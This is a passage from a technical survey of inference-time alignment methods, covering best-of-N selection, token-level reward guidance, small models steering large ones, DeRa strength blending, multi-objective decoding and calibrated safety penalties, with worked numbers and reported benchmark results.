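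Pooling also protects against personal mistakes. A handful of answers can't show whether a doctor disagrees with the majority because she knows more or because she has a bad habit, and a personal reward fitted to those answers will reflect either one. If several doctors disagree with the majority in the same way, expertise is a more likely explanation, although a profession can share a bad habit too.

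A first test could use MultiPref, the dataset with labels from both crowd workers and people with a graduate degree in the subject. Researchers could train a model on the crowd's labels to learn how preferences vary, adapt it to the graduates using ten of their answers, and measure accuracy only on pairs where the two groups disagree. If the adapted model did no better on those pairs than the model trained only on the crowd's labels, the range of preferences among crowd workers would not include the graduates' standards.

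A single expert can't easily check whether adaptation has worked for her. Confirming that it has raised accuracy from 60% to 70% takes roughly 200 of her judgments, many times more than the adaptation used. Ten specialists could judge 20 pairs each, which would show whether the method works for the panel on average but not whether it works for any particular specialist.

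## How can a reward steer a model without retraining it?

A reward can steer a model by selecting among its finished answers, or by changing the probability of each token as it writes. The best token-by-token methods have roughly matched offline DPO in experiments. They don't reduce the number of comparisons needed to learn the reward, and they require extra computation for every answer, so they make most sense for preferences that change often or apply to few people.

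### Choosing among finished answers

Suppose an answer's reward is higher than that of a share $u$ of the reference model's answers. Best-of-N returns this answer only if the other N − 1 samples all score lower, so it multiplies the answer's probability by about

$$N u^{N-1}.$$

With N = 4, an answer near the top becomes four times as likely, and the median answer half as likely. The ideal reweighting multiplies each answer's probability by $\exp(w \times \text{reward})$, up to normalization. Because $u^{N-1}$ equals $\exp((N-1)\ln u)$, best-of-N is the ideal reweighting for a slightly different reward, $\ln u$, at an alignment strength of N − 1. Best-of-N therefore depends only on how the answers rank, not on the size of the gaps between their rewards.

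The difference between best-of-N and the ideal solution is often small. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, under strong assumptions, the two become equivalent in the limit. In its simulations with over 1,000 possible outcomes, the KL divergence between them stayed below 0.01 for every N up to 1,000.

Best-of-n matches the ideal reweighting less closely when there are few possible answers. In the earlier example, the reference model gave three possible answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and their rewards were 0, 1 and 2. Best-of-4 changes the probabilities to 13%, 53% and 34%, for an average reward of 1.21. An ideal reweighting that moved equally far from the reference model would average 1.26.

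Averaging the logarithm of $N u^{N-1}$ over the answers that best-of-N returns gives its KL divergence from the reference model:

$$\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

Researchers long treated this formula as exact. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is an upper bound. The bound is nearly exact if the N samples rarely repeat an answer, but it can be far too high otherwise. For example, a model with only two equally likely answers can never move by more than 0.69, however large N is.

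| Answers sampled (N) | Upper bound on KL divergence | Highest possible win rate against one sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% |

Each row after the first uses four times as many samples as the one before, but the last two steps add only 1.2 and 1.3 to the bound. The win rates come from another result by Beirami and colleagues, N/(N + 1), where a win means that the reward model gives the selected answer the higher score. By that measure, going from 16 samples to 64 gains at most four points.

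*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that no method that only samples and scores answers can achieve a higher win rate than best-of-N. Best-of-N can still pick bad answers that the reward model overrates, and *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) warns that more samples can make this worse.

Selection also can't find an answer that the model doesn't write, as *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) points out. If a model gives an excellent answer once in 10,000 tries, best-of-64 has a 0.6% chance of finding one.

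### The soft version

Soft best-of-N also samples N answers, but picks one at random with probability proportional to $\exp(w \times \text{reward})$. If four answers have rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 2 and $w$ is 1, their chances of being picked are 8%, 8%, 22% and 61%. A very large $w$ gives ordinary best-of-N, while $w = 0$ is the same as sampling from the reference model.

The advantage is that the strength no longer depends on how many samples a team can afford. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the ideal distribution and the soft version is at most

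$$\frac{\sinh^2(w/2)}{N}.$$

Sixteen samples guarantee a divergence below 0.02 at $w = 1$. At $w = 10$, which corresponds to the common training value β = 0.1, even a looser bound of 0.1 requires about 55,000 samples. The true divergence may be much smaller than these bounds, but strong alignment needs many more samples than weak alignment.

A variant called Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of samples. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that this closely approximates the ideal distribution if rewards are uniformly distributed.

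### Why unfinished answers are hard to score

Choosing among whole answers is inefficient when quality depends on many separate parts. Suppose an answer has ten sentences, and each independently has a 50% chance of being good. The model would have to write about 1,000 answers to get one with ten good sentences. If it instead wrote four versions of each sentence and kept the best before going on, it would have a 52% chance of getting all ten right while writing only as much text as four full answers.

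A reward can also steer the choice of each token. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the general rule, which is to multiply each possible next token's probability by the exponential of $w$ times a score for the answer so far. That score is hard to get because an ordinary reward model learns only from finished answers.

Suppose an answer to the patient with two drugs begins "You can take both". The reference model is equally likely to stop there, with a reward of 0, or to add "but at least six hours apart", with a reward of 2, so the expected final reward is 1. A reward model that scores the fragment as a finished answer gives it 0, which steers generation away from the words that lead to the good answer.

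The expected final reward of a fragment is called its value, $V$. Methods that use it sample the next token $y_t$ from

$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \times \exp\big(w\,V(x, y_{\leq t})\big),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far and $y_{\leq t}$ includes the new token. This is itself an approximation. The exact multiplier averages $\exp(w \times \text{reward})$ over the possible endings, which gives 4.19 in the example at $w = 1$, while the formula gives 2.72. The gap grows with $w$.

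### Three ways to score a fragment

ARGS, a method from 2024, scores each partial answer with an ordinary reward model, as if the answer were finished. This needs no new training, but the scores are unreliable. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) found in *GenARM* that ARGS often produced gibberish as answers got longer.

A more accurate but slow approach completes the answer for each candidate token and scores the full answer. In her talk *Alignment on the Fly*, Huang, who worked on GenARM, said that a 500-token response would take 14 hours this way. Transfer-Q, a practical version, is faster because it writes only 20 more tokens for each of ten candidates, but the reward model is then scoring incomplete answers again.

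**Learning the value.** Controlled decoding trains a second model to predict the final reward from each partial answer. With enough data, the best prediction is the average reward of all answers that begin that way, which is $V$. But a dataset usually contains only one ending for any long partial answer, so the model must learn the average from single examples.

In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that this training tends to give nearly every token the same value. They instead required only that the predictions across an answer average to its reward. On Qwen3-1.7B, this raised the harmlessness score from 13.0 to 16.3 and the helpfulness score from 3.1 to 5.5. The unsteered model scored −6.5 and 1.8. ARGS improved harmlessness only to −3.5 and cut helpfulness to −9.6. These scores come from a reward model, so only the differences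 matter. Many sets of token values have the same average, however, so the predictions are no longer strictly expected rewards.

**Predicting rewards token by token.** GenARM builds the reward out of token probabilities from the start. Its reward model is a language model $\pi_r$, and an answer's reward is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

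Training uses ordinary comparisons and adjusts $\pi_r$ until preferred answers have higher totals than rejected ones. To write an answer, GenARM samples each token from

$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \times \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{w}.$$

If the reference model gives "can" a probability of 60% and "should" 40%, while $\pi_r$ gives them 20% and 80%, the products at $w = 1$ are 0.12 and 0.32. Rescaling these to sum to 100% gives "can" 27% and "should" 73%. At $w = 2$, "should" reaches 91%. Each new token takes one pass through each model, because $\pi_r$ scores the whole vocabulary at once. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes another reward model that does this.

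Xu and colleagues prove that writing the reward as a log-probability doesn't restrict which preferences it can represent. Any reward can take this form after subtracting a constant for each prompt, which doesn't change how answers to the same prompt compare. The sampling rule is approximate, because it rescales the probabilities at every token rather than once over whole answers.

Xu and colleagues tested four methods on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They used GPT-4 to compare the results with those of the same model trained with DPO. One of the methods, CARDS, builds an answer from short segments, keeping those that an ordinary reward model scores well.

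| Method | Score against DPO (wins plus half of ties) | Seconds per 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 27% | 7.7 |
| Transfer-Q | 34% | 130.5 |
| CARDS | 42% | 87.1 |
| GenARM | 51% | 7.3 |

With 300 prompts, chance alone can easily shift these scores by three points, so GenARM and DPO were about level.

### Small models that steer large ones

A small reward model can guide a much larger language model without training the large one. Xu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter GenARM model to steer the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 and recovered over 70% of the improvement gained by training the full model with DPO. This method also beat best-of-16, which needs 16 complete answers from the large model.

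Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMdoctor*, argue that such a guide can limit the large model. In GenARM's formula, a high enough $w$ makes $\pi_r$ outweigh the reference model, and the output becomes whatever the small model would write. To train their own guide, they prompt the large model to answer well and then badly, and measure how much each token's probability differs between the two prompts. Only tokens with a large difference get a reward, which is positive in answers that people preferred and negative in those they rejected.

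A pair of small models offers another way around the problem. One is aligned, and its twin is the same model before alignment. By DPO's formula, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities acts as a reward, so the large model can sample from

$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{large}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \times \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{twin}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

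Setting λ to 1 applies the alignment at the strength used to train the small model. If alignment raised the small model's probability of writing "ask" from 10% to 30%, the large model's probability for "ask" triples before rescaling. If the small model gives a wrong drug name a probability of 40% both before and after alignment, the ratio is 1 and the mistake has no effect on the large model. Proxy-tuning and emulated fine-tuning apply this idea to language models. The models need the same vocabulary because the formula combines their probabilities token by token.

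In September 2026, Xie, Zhang and Gong, in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, extended the method to image and video generators. These models start with random noise and repeatedly adjust it, following a predicted direction called the velocity. The method, AlignGraft, adds the difference between the small models' velocities to the large model's:

$$v = v_{\text{large}} + \lambda\,(v_{\text{aligned}} - v_{\text{twin}}).$$

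A pair of 2.5-billion-parameter Stable Diffusion models steered the 8-billion-parameter version. This raised the large model's score from 0.68 to 0.90 on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right places. Most of the gain came from positioning, which improved from 0.28 to 0.91. The small aligned model scored higher on GenEval by itself (0.93), but the steered large model scored higher on a measure of human preference (0.336 against 0.332). All these scores came from automatic evaluators, and the experiments didn't include a large model trained directly on the same reward.

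Xie and colleagues describe the extra computation as small. Each step takes one extra pass through each of the two small models. If computation is proportional to the number of parameters, that adds about 60% for these image models, but only about 20% in their video experiment, where two 1.3-billion-parameter models steered a 14-billion-parameter model.

### Cutting the cost

Small models can also write the drafts, as in Guided Speculative Inference (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025), which works through a problem one reasoning step at a time.

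1. *Draft.* A small model writes several versions of the next step.
2. *Score.* A reward model scores each version, and the large model calculates how likely it would have been to write it. The large model can do this in a single pass, which is much faster than writing the step.
3. *Choose.* Soft best-of-N picks a version using the corrected reward $r + \frac{1}{w}\ln(\pi_{\text{large}}/\pi_{\text{small}})$.
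4. *Check.* If the chosen version's corrected reward is below a threshold, the large model writes its own versions and soft best-of-N chooses among those.

The correction lets the small model's drafts stand in for the large model's. Geuter and colleagues used $w = 20$ and an acceptance threshold of 0.5. Suppose a step has a reward of 0.80. If the small model is five times as likely as the large model to write it, the corrected reward is 0.72 and the step passes. If the small model is 1,000 times as likely to write it, the corrected reward is 0.45 and the method rejects the step, even if it is correct. They found cases of this where the two models differed only in wording.

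One test used a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to draft for a 14-billion-parameter one, with 16 versions per step. The method completed 51% more steps per second than soft best-of-N with the large model alone, and accuracy fell by about 3% in relative terms. The time to finish a whole problem fell by up to 28%. But each model ran on its own graphics processor, so the method used three processors instead of the two needed for the large model and reward model alone. The tests covered mathematics and science problems, not human preferences.

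Hu and colleagues save computation by steering only some of the tokens. Their method measures the entropy of the next-token distribution and uses the value model only when the entropy exceeds a threshold, typically about 1. If the next word is 99% certain, the entropy is about 0.06 and the language model continues without the value model. If "safe", "risky" and "dangerous" are equally likely, the entropy is 1.10 and the method uses the value model.

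The best results usually came from steering 20% to 80% of tokens. Steering about 20% generally matched best-of-8 with roughly a quarter of the computation. Steering every token sometimes made answers worse. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because the value model's scores are noisy and can conflict with the language model's probabilities.

The paper acknowledges that entropy can miss confident mistakes. A model that assigns 95% probability to "safe" has an entropy of only 0.2, so the value model wouldn't correct it even if the drugs were dangerous together.

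### How steering compares with training

| Study | Model and source of reward | Result | Added computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | LLaMA 7B; human comparisons | 51% against DPO | A 7B guide at every token |
| Shen and colleagues | LLaMA 7B; human comparisons | 61% against DPO | A guide model at every token |
| Xu and colleagues | Tulu 2 70B; AI-labelled comparisons | Over 70% of DPO's improvement | A 7B guide, roughly 10% |
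| Shen and colleagues | Tulu 2 70B; preference comparisons | 82.5% against a fixed baseline; DPO scored 82.0% | A 7B guide, roughly 10% |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen3 base models, 0.6B to 4B; a large public reward model | Matched the official post-trained versions on most tests | A value model of equal size, at 20–40% of tokens |

AI judges or reward models did all of these evaluations. Shen and colleagues' 61% is a clear lead over DPO, but their half-point lead at 70 billion parameters is well within the margin of error. The LLaMA and Tulu 2 models date from 2023, and answers in Xu and colleagues' LLaMA tests were at most 128 tokens long, which gave steering little chance to go wrong.

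Hu and colleagues used newer models. However, their judge and the reward model they used to train their value model both come from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, whose models learned from the same 26 million comparisons. The two probably share many preferences, although Hu and colleagues call the judge independent. A smaller check with GPT-4o as the judge gave similar relative results. The steered Llama 3 base models still scored lower than their post-trained versions on helpfulness and honesty, partly because the base models wrote less fluently.

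DPO is also a fairly weak baseline, since online training usually beats it. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues compared GenARM with reinforcement learning at balancing helpfulness and harmlessness on the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model. With GPT-4 as the judge, GenARM did about as well as a policy trained on a weighted sum of two reward models. None of these studies reports varying the number of comparisons, so they give no evidence that steering needs fewer expert labels than training.

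### When retraining is cheaper

Training costs a lot once, while steering costs a little more every time someone uses the model. *HyperAlign* (2026), a study of image generators, compares them with the formula

$$\text{total time} = \text{training time} + \text{time per prompt} \times \text{number of prompts}.$$

Two test-time methods took 66 and 83 hours to produce images for 1,000 prompts. HyperAlign, which trains a network to adjust the generator for each prompt, took 8 hours to train and less than one hour to produce the images. Including training, HyperAlign would take less time than the faster test-time method after about 120 images.

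The same arithmetic works for language models. Suppose a training run takes as much compute as writing a million answers. Best-of-16 writes 15 extra answers per request, so its extra compute exceeds the training run's after about 67,000 requests. A hospital with 100 requests a day would take almost two years to reach that number. Steering that adds 20% to the compute for each answer would take five million requests to match the training run. If each of the 230 million people who ask ChatGPT about health every week asked one question, OpenAI would pass five million requests in under four hours.

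A fixed preference that serves many people is therefore usually worth training into the model. A team can still use steering to find the behaviour it wants, then train the model to imitate the steered answers. Xie and colleagues note that this training is worthwhile when there are many requests, but not when there are many different rewards or the underlying model changes often.

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds, in a simplified mathematical model, that extra sampling is a better use of computing than extra training when the reward model is good and the task is easy enough. This advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

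### Training a model for later selection

Training can also prepare a model for best-of-N. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on the rewards it gets after selection, instead of the rewards of single answers. It handles several rewards at once, extending an earlier method, InfAlign, that handled one.

In their simplest example, answers range from 0 to 1. One group of users wants 0 and has the reward $1 - y^2$, while the other wants 1 and has the reward $1 - (1-y)^2$. Ordinary training on the average of the two rewards, without a KL penalty, produces a model that always answers 0.5. Both groups get a reward of 0.75, and best-of-N can't improve either group's reward because all the samples are identical.

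If the model will use best-of-2 with each user's own reward, the best policy spreads its answers evenly between 0 and 1. Each group's average reward then rises to 0.83. For larger N, the best policy puts more of its answers near 0 and 1.

A model like this could serve a panel of doctors who disagree about whether to urge clinic visits. It would write both kinds of answer, and each doctor's reward would be used to pick between them. Without this selection, a user would get a random answer from the whole range, and in the example their average reward would fall to 0.67, below what ordinary training gives.

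## How can the strength and mix of alignment be adjusted at test time?

A team can adjust the strength of alignment by blending a model's outputs from before and after alignment. It can adjust the mix of goals by blending models or rewards trained for different goals. Adding a direction to the model's internal activity or stating a policy in the prompt requires fewer resources, but the effect of a given setting is harder to predict.

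### What a change in strength does

Suppose a reference model can give three answers to a question, with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The table shows the result of reweighting the probabilities by $\exp(w \times \text{reward})$ at different alignment strengths $w$.

| Strength $w$ | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
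| 0 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 35% | 27% | 37% | 1.0 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 9% | 19% | 71% | 1.6 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 0.2% | 4% | 96% | 2.0 | 2.11 |

Raising $w$ from 1 to 2 adds 0.6 to the average reward. Raising it from 2 to 4 adds only about 0.3, but moves the model away from the reference model by the same additional amount. At high settings, the model therefore departs more from the reference model's behaviour for the same gain in reward.

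### Turning one trained model up or down

DeRa, the method in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, can compute the row for $w = 2$ from the two rows above it without using the rewards. Training at $w = 1$ multiplied the three reference probabilities by 0.50, 1.37 and 3.73. Squaring these factors gives 0.25, 1.88 and 13.9. Multiplying the reference probabilities by the squares and rescaling gives 9%, 19% and 71%, as in the table.

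The power of 2 used here is the value of a setting called λ. A value of 0 gives the reference model, 1 gives the trained model, and 2 doubles the strength of alignment.

DeRa applies the blend to each token. Both models give every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. DeRa uses

$$\text{score} = \lambda \times \text{aligned score} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{reference score}.$$

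If the aligned model gives "ask" a score of 3 and the reference model gives it 1, the blended score is 2 at λ = 0.5 and 5 at λ = 2.

The blend is exact when applied to whole answers but approximate when applied token by token, because early tokens are chosen without accounting for how blending will change the rest of the answer. Suppose a patient asks about taking two drugs. Half the time, the reference model writes "Ask a pharmacist first", which has a reward of 1. Otherwise it begins "You can take both", then is equally likely to stop there (reward 0) or to add "at least six hours apart" (reward 2).

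After training at $w = 1$, the model begins "You can take both" 61% of the time and adds the timing in 88% of those answers. At $w = 2$, the exact solution would use that opening 79% of the time, but blending token by token gives 70%. A higher strength makes the model more likely to add the timing, which makes the opening a better choice. Blending doesn't account for this because it calculates the opening's probability from models that add the timing less often.

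In practice, the approximation worked well on summaries of Reddit posts. The DeRa paper compared blends made from a model trained at β = 0.1 with models retrained at values from 0.2 to 0.01. With PaLM 2 as the judge, blends and retrained models had similar win rates. Both did better with a β below 0.1, so the original training had constrained the model too much. On another measure, whether a model gave higher probability to the summaries people preferred, the gap between blends and retrained models grew as λ rose above 1.

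When asked how to make a fake credit card, the chat model Zephyr 7B responded differently depending on λ. At λ = 0, it gave instructions. At λ = 1/6, it said it didn't condone crime but still offered a general overview. At λ = 1, it warned against the idea. At λ = 10, it still warned the user, but its words started running together.

DeRa doubles the time and memory needed to write an answer because it runs two models. A team can avoid this by using DeRa to find a good strength and then retraining once at that value.

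### Going past the trained strength

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, avoid storing a second full model. They copy the model's bottom layer, insert the copy before the original layers, and train only the copy. At test time, the method runs the input through the model with and without the copy and blends the two sets of scores. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, training took 50 minutes, versus over three and a half hours for the full model. Each answer still needs two passes and twice the memory for storing the conversation.

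The table shows this model's results on two benchmarks graded by AI judges. Arena-Hard measures win rates on difficult user requests, and MT-Bench scores the first and second replies in a conversation out of 10.

| λ | Arena-Hard | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 7.43 | 7.01 |
| 0.5 | 30.5% | 8.17 | 7.53 |
| 1 | 45.1% | 8.21 | 6.70 |
| 1.5 | 50.8% | 8.48 | 5.94 |
| 2 | 50.3% | 8.51 | 5.58 |

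A team that tested only first replies might choose λ = 2, and its users would then get worse follow-up answers than before alignment.

Zhu and colleagues attribute this to their preference data, which contained only single exchanges. But they also trained the full model with DPO on the same data, and using DeRa to raise that model to λ = 2 improved the score of its second replies from 7.80 to 8.28. So the added layer is probably at least part of the problem.

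Doubling the alignment strength with DeRa doesn't help every model. It raised the Arena-Hard win rate from 45.5% to 58.0% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 26.2% to 36.3% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but it cut the rate from 15.6% to 9.9% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

The effect of λ can also be uneven between 0 and 1. Zhu and colleagues trained the extra layer on short solutions to mathematics problems, so that λ controlled how long a model reasoned before answering. Much of the change came around λ = 0.5. Values below 0 pushed the model away from short solutions, and the 7-billion-parameter version reasoned for longer and was more accurate than the original.

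They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to imitate a blend, which removes the extra computation at test time. At λ = 1.5, the new model solved 41% of problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 37.5% for the aligned model used in the blend, a difference of about one of the competition's 30 problems. At λ = 10, the new model used half as many tokens as the original model but solved only 30%.

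Blending also works for image generators. *DeRaDiff* (2026) adapts DeRa to them. *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance* (Jin, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) blends the directions that the aligned and original models predict at each step.

They tested this on a version of Stable Diffusion trained to write legible text in images. Training had raised text accuracy from 54% to 89% and lowered an automatic aesthetic score from 5.40 to 5.20. At λ = 2.8, accuracy reached 93% and the aesthetic score fell to 5.00. At λ = 0.4, accuracy was 79%, which kept about 70% of the gain from training.

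Even the property that training rewarded can decline when λ is high. Another model was trained to make images that were hard to compress. Its compression ratio rose from 1.35 at λ = 1 to 1.43 at λ = 1.6, then fell to 1.37 at λ = 3. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes training has reached the exact optimum, which real training may not. It also assumes the standard objective with a KL penalty, and some of the training algorithms they used have a different optimum.

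### Combining models trained for different goals

A team may want to adjust several goals separately, such as caution and frankness. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, train one model for each goal and combine their probabilities as the answer is written. For goals with weights $a_i$ that sum to 1, their method, multi-objective decoding, uses

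$$\pi(y_t) \propto \prod_i \pi_i(y_t)^{a_i},$$

where $\pi_i$ is the model trained for goal $i$. This follows from the same formula as DeRa. If every model started from the same reference model and trained with the same β, the product corresponds to a single model trained on the weighted sum of their rewards. Like DeRa, it is only approximate token by token.

Suppose a cautious model gives three answers probabilities of 70%, 28% and 2%, while a frank model gives them 2%, 28% and 70%. With equal weights, the combined probabilities are 23%, 54% and 23%. The middle answer becomes the most likely, although it was not the most likely under either model. The method can therefore find compromises, provided that both models give them a reasonable probability.

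Running a separate model for each goal takes a lot of compute. Rewarded soups, a method from 2023, averages the models' weights instead, so only one model has to run. The models must have the same architecture and starting point.

Averaging models' weights isn't guaranteed to work in general, because a model's output isn't a simple sum of its weights. Suppose one model multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, while another multiplies it by −2 and then by −3. Both multiply the input by 6, but averaging their weights gives 0 and 0, so the merged model always outputs 0. Shi and colleagues point out that the attention layers of language models allow similar sign reversals. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point are unlikely to differ this much, which probably explains why averaging often works. If the models differ only in their final linear layer, averaging their weights is equivalent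 to multi-objective decoding.

With equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, multi-objective decoding got a 12.8% higher overall reward than rewarded soups. It did worse than retraining on the weighted rewards when balancing harmlessness and humour, but retraining needs a new run for every mix of weights.

### Why an equal mix can disappoint

Shi and colleagues also combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models, one trained for safety and the other on general feedback. The table shows their scores on tests of general reasoning, school mathematics and coding.

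| Model or mix (coding / safety / general) | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 49.1 | 33.0 | 41.7 |
| Safety model | 48.3 | 45.5 | 26.2 |
| General model | 49.4 | 49.5 | 27.4 |
| 33% / 33% / 34% | 55.7 | 48.5 | 22.0 |
| 57% / 10% / 33% | 55.0 | 49.0 | 35.4 |
| 75% / 10% / 15% | 53.0 | 44.0 | 45.1 |

The equal mix scored higher on reasoning than any of the three models but lower on coding than all of them. A mix with 75% of the weight on the coding model was better at coding than the coding model alone. The three models' separate scores would not have predicted either result. Code may be more sensitive to blending than prose is, because one wrong token can break a program.

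Researchers usually judge a range of mixes with a trade-off curve. They run the model at several settings, such as 0% to 100% weight on helpfulness in steps of 10%, and plot the average helpfulness and harmlessness scores for each. A setting is on the Pareto front, and so worth considering, if no other setting does at least as well on both goals and better on one.

Each point on the curve is an average over many prompts, so a middle point can come from a model that gives balanced answers or from one that answers some prompts very helpfully and refuses others. A doctor choosing a setting would need to read the answers as well as the curve.

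### Training one reward model for every mix

*PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares two measures of these curves. Hypervolume is the area between the curve and a fixed poor result, so larger is better. The match score multiplies each goal's weight by the score the answers achieved on it, adds the results, and averages over all settings. It is higher when answers do well on the goals the user asked for.

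| Method | Hypervolume | Match score |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 69.8 | 1.40 |
| Multi-objective decoding | 90.0 | 2.15 |
| GenARM | 99.3 | 0.80 |
| PARM | 113.4 | 2.59 |

GenARM, which steers a model with token-by-token rewards, needs a separate reward model for each goal. Its Pareto front enclosed more area than multi-objective decoding's, but its match score was the lowest. The results from its different settings clustered together and left gaps, so users could get a different balance from the one they requested.

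Lin and colleagues attribute this to training the reward models separately. PARM trains one reward model that takes the desired weights $\alpha$ as an input and changes its own parameters accordingly:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_0 + s\,B\,W(\alpha)\,A.$$

$\theta_0$ is the original set of parameters, $s$ is a constant, and $A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices that stay fixed after training. Only part of the small matrix $W$ depends on $\alpha$. Each training batch uses new random mixing weights, so the reward model is trained on the whole range of mixes instead of only the extremes.

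With three goals, PARM took 39 seconds to generate 512 tokens, compared with 48 for GenARM and 59 for a version of multi-objective decoding that uses small models to steer a large one. PARM uses one reward model instead of GenARM's three, but this saved only about a fifth of GenARM's time, partly because the main language model still has to run.

PARM reduces computing but not labelling, because its training data needs comparisons for every goal. Lin and colleagues used 8,000 training examples with separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. Three specialists judging both would make twice as many decisions as they would judging only one.

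An intermediate setting can also produce a strange answer. When a user asked how to commit insurance fraud undetected, PARM complied when all the weight was on helpfulness and refused when it was all on harmlessness. At equal weights, it offered steps to reduce the risk of getting caught, starting with making only accurate claims. Lin and colleagues present this as a successful balance, but a clear refusal with an offer of legitimate help would be better.

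### Setting a safety limit instead of a weight

Choosing weights by hand is awkward because nobody knows in advance what "30% harmlessness" will do. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* lets a team set a limit on average harm and then calculates the weight. The method, LARA, uses one model to score helpfulness, $r$, and another to score harm, $c$, and ranks answers by

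$$r(x,y) - \mu\,c(x,y),$$

where μ is the penalty for harm. It finds μ in three steps.

1. *Sample.* The reference model writes 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts.
2. *Estimate.* For any value of μ, the method reweights these answers to estimate the average harm the steered model would cause.
3. *Search.* Average harm never rises as μ increases, so the method can keep halving the range until it finds the smallest penalty that meets the limit.

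This calibration needs no new human labels, although training the two scoring models does. The table shows the penalties for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using the best of 20 answers. Lower harm scores mean safer answers.

| Limit on average harm | Penalty μ | Harm measured |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
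| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | Impossible | – |

Equal changes in the limit require very different changes in the penalty, μ. Raising μ from 0.27 to 0.61 lowered the harm score by 0.24, while raising it from 1.66 to 17.4 lowered it by only 0.14. Someone adjusting μ by hand could easily mistake a large change in μ for a large gain in safety. The calculation also shows when no penalty can meet the limit because the reference model doesn't write safe enough answers.

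The theory applies to choosing among whole answers. When a reward steers individual tokens, the calculated penalty is a reasonable starting point but no longer guarantees that average harm stays under the limit. Even for whole answers, a limit on the average allows one very dangerous answer if enough others are harmless. The calibration prompts must also resemble the questions users will ask.

Among the test-time methods, LARA with best-of-N had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness according to two separate reward models, though fine-tuning with the same kind of limit did better. GPT-4o-mini's ratings differed little between penalties. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings were correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward models' scores, which suggests that it was mostly rating overall quality. LARA's developers therefore trust the reward models more. People would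 have to compare the answers to show whether a lower harm score means less harm.

### Adding a direction to the model's activity

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, as it writes. Researchers collect activations while the model shows a trait and while it doesn't, then subtract the average without the trait from the average with it to get a direction $v$. Adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations $h$, giving $h + a v$, strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

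*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) automates this for traits such as flattery and making up facts. Given a description of a trait, an AI model writes five pairs of opposing instructions and a set of questions. The target model answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and the difference in its activations between the two is the direction. This requires no human comparisons, but the direction reflects the first model's interpretation of the trait, which may differ from an expert's.

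Steering adds almost no overhead per answer, but strong steering reduced general knowledge scores in the persona experiments. The multiplier $a$ has no fixed relationship to the alignment strength $w$, so a team has to find a suitable value by testing.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for steering two Gemma 2 models to work a given concept into their answers while still following the user's instructions fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than the methods that changed activations. The result may not carry over to every kind of preference, because bringing up a concept is easier to describe than balancing caution against frankness. Still, it makes a prompt the sensible first thing to try.

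### Stating a policy in the prompt

A policy in the prompt can express distinctions that a single number can't. For example, a hospital could tell a model to discuss doses with clinicians but refer patients to a pharmacist. The hospital could change this policy just by editing the text.

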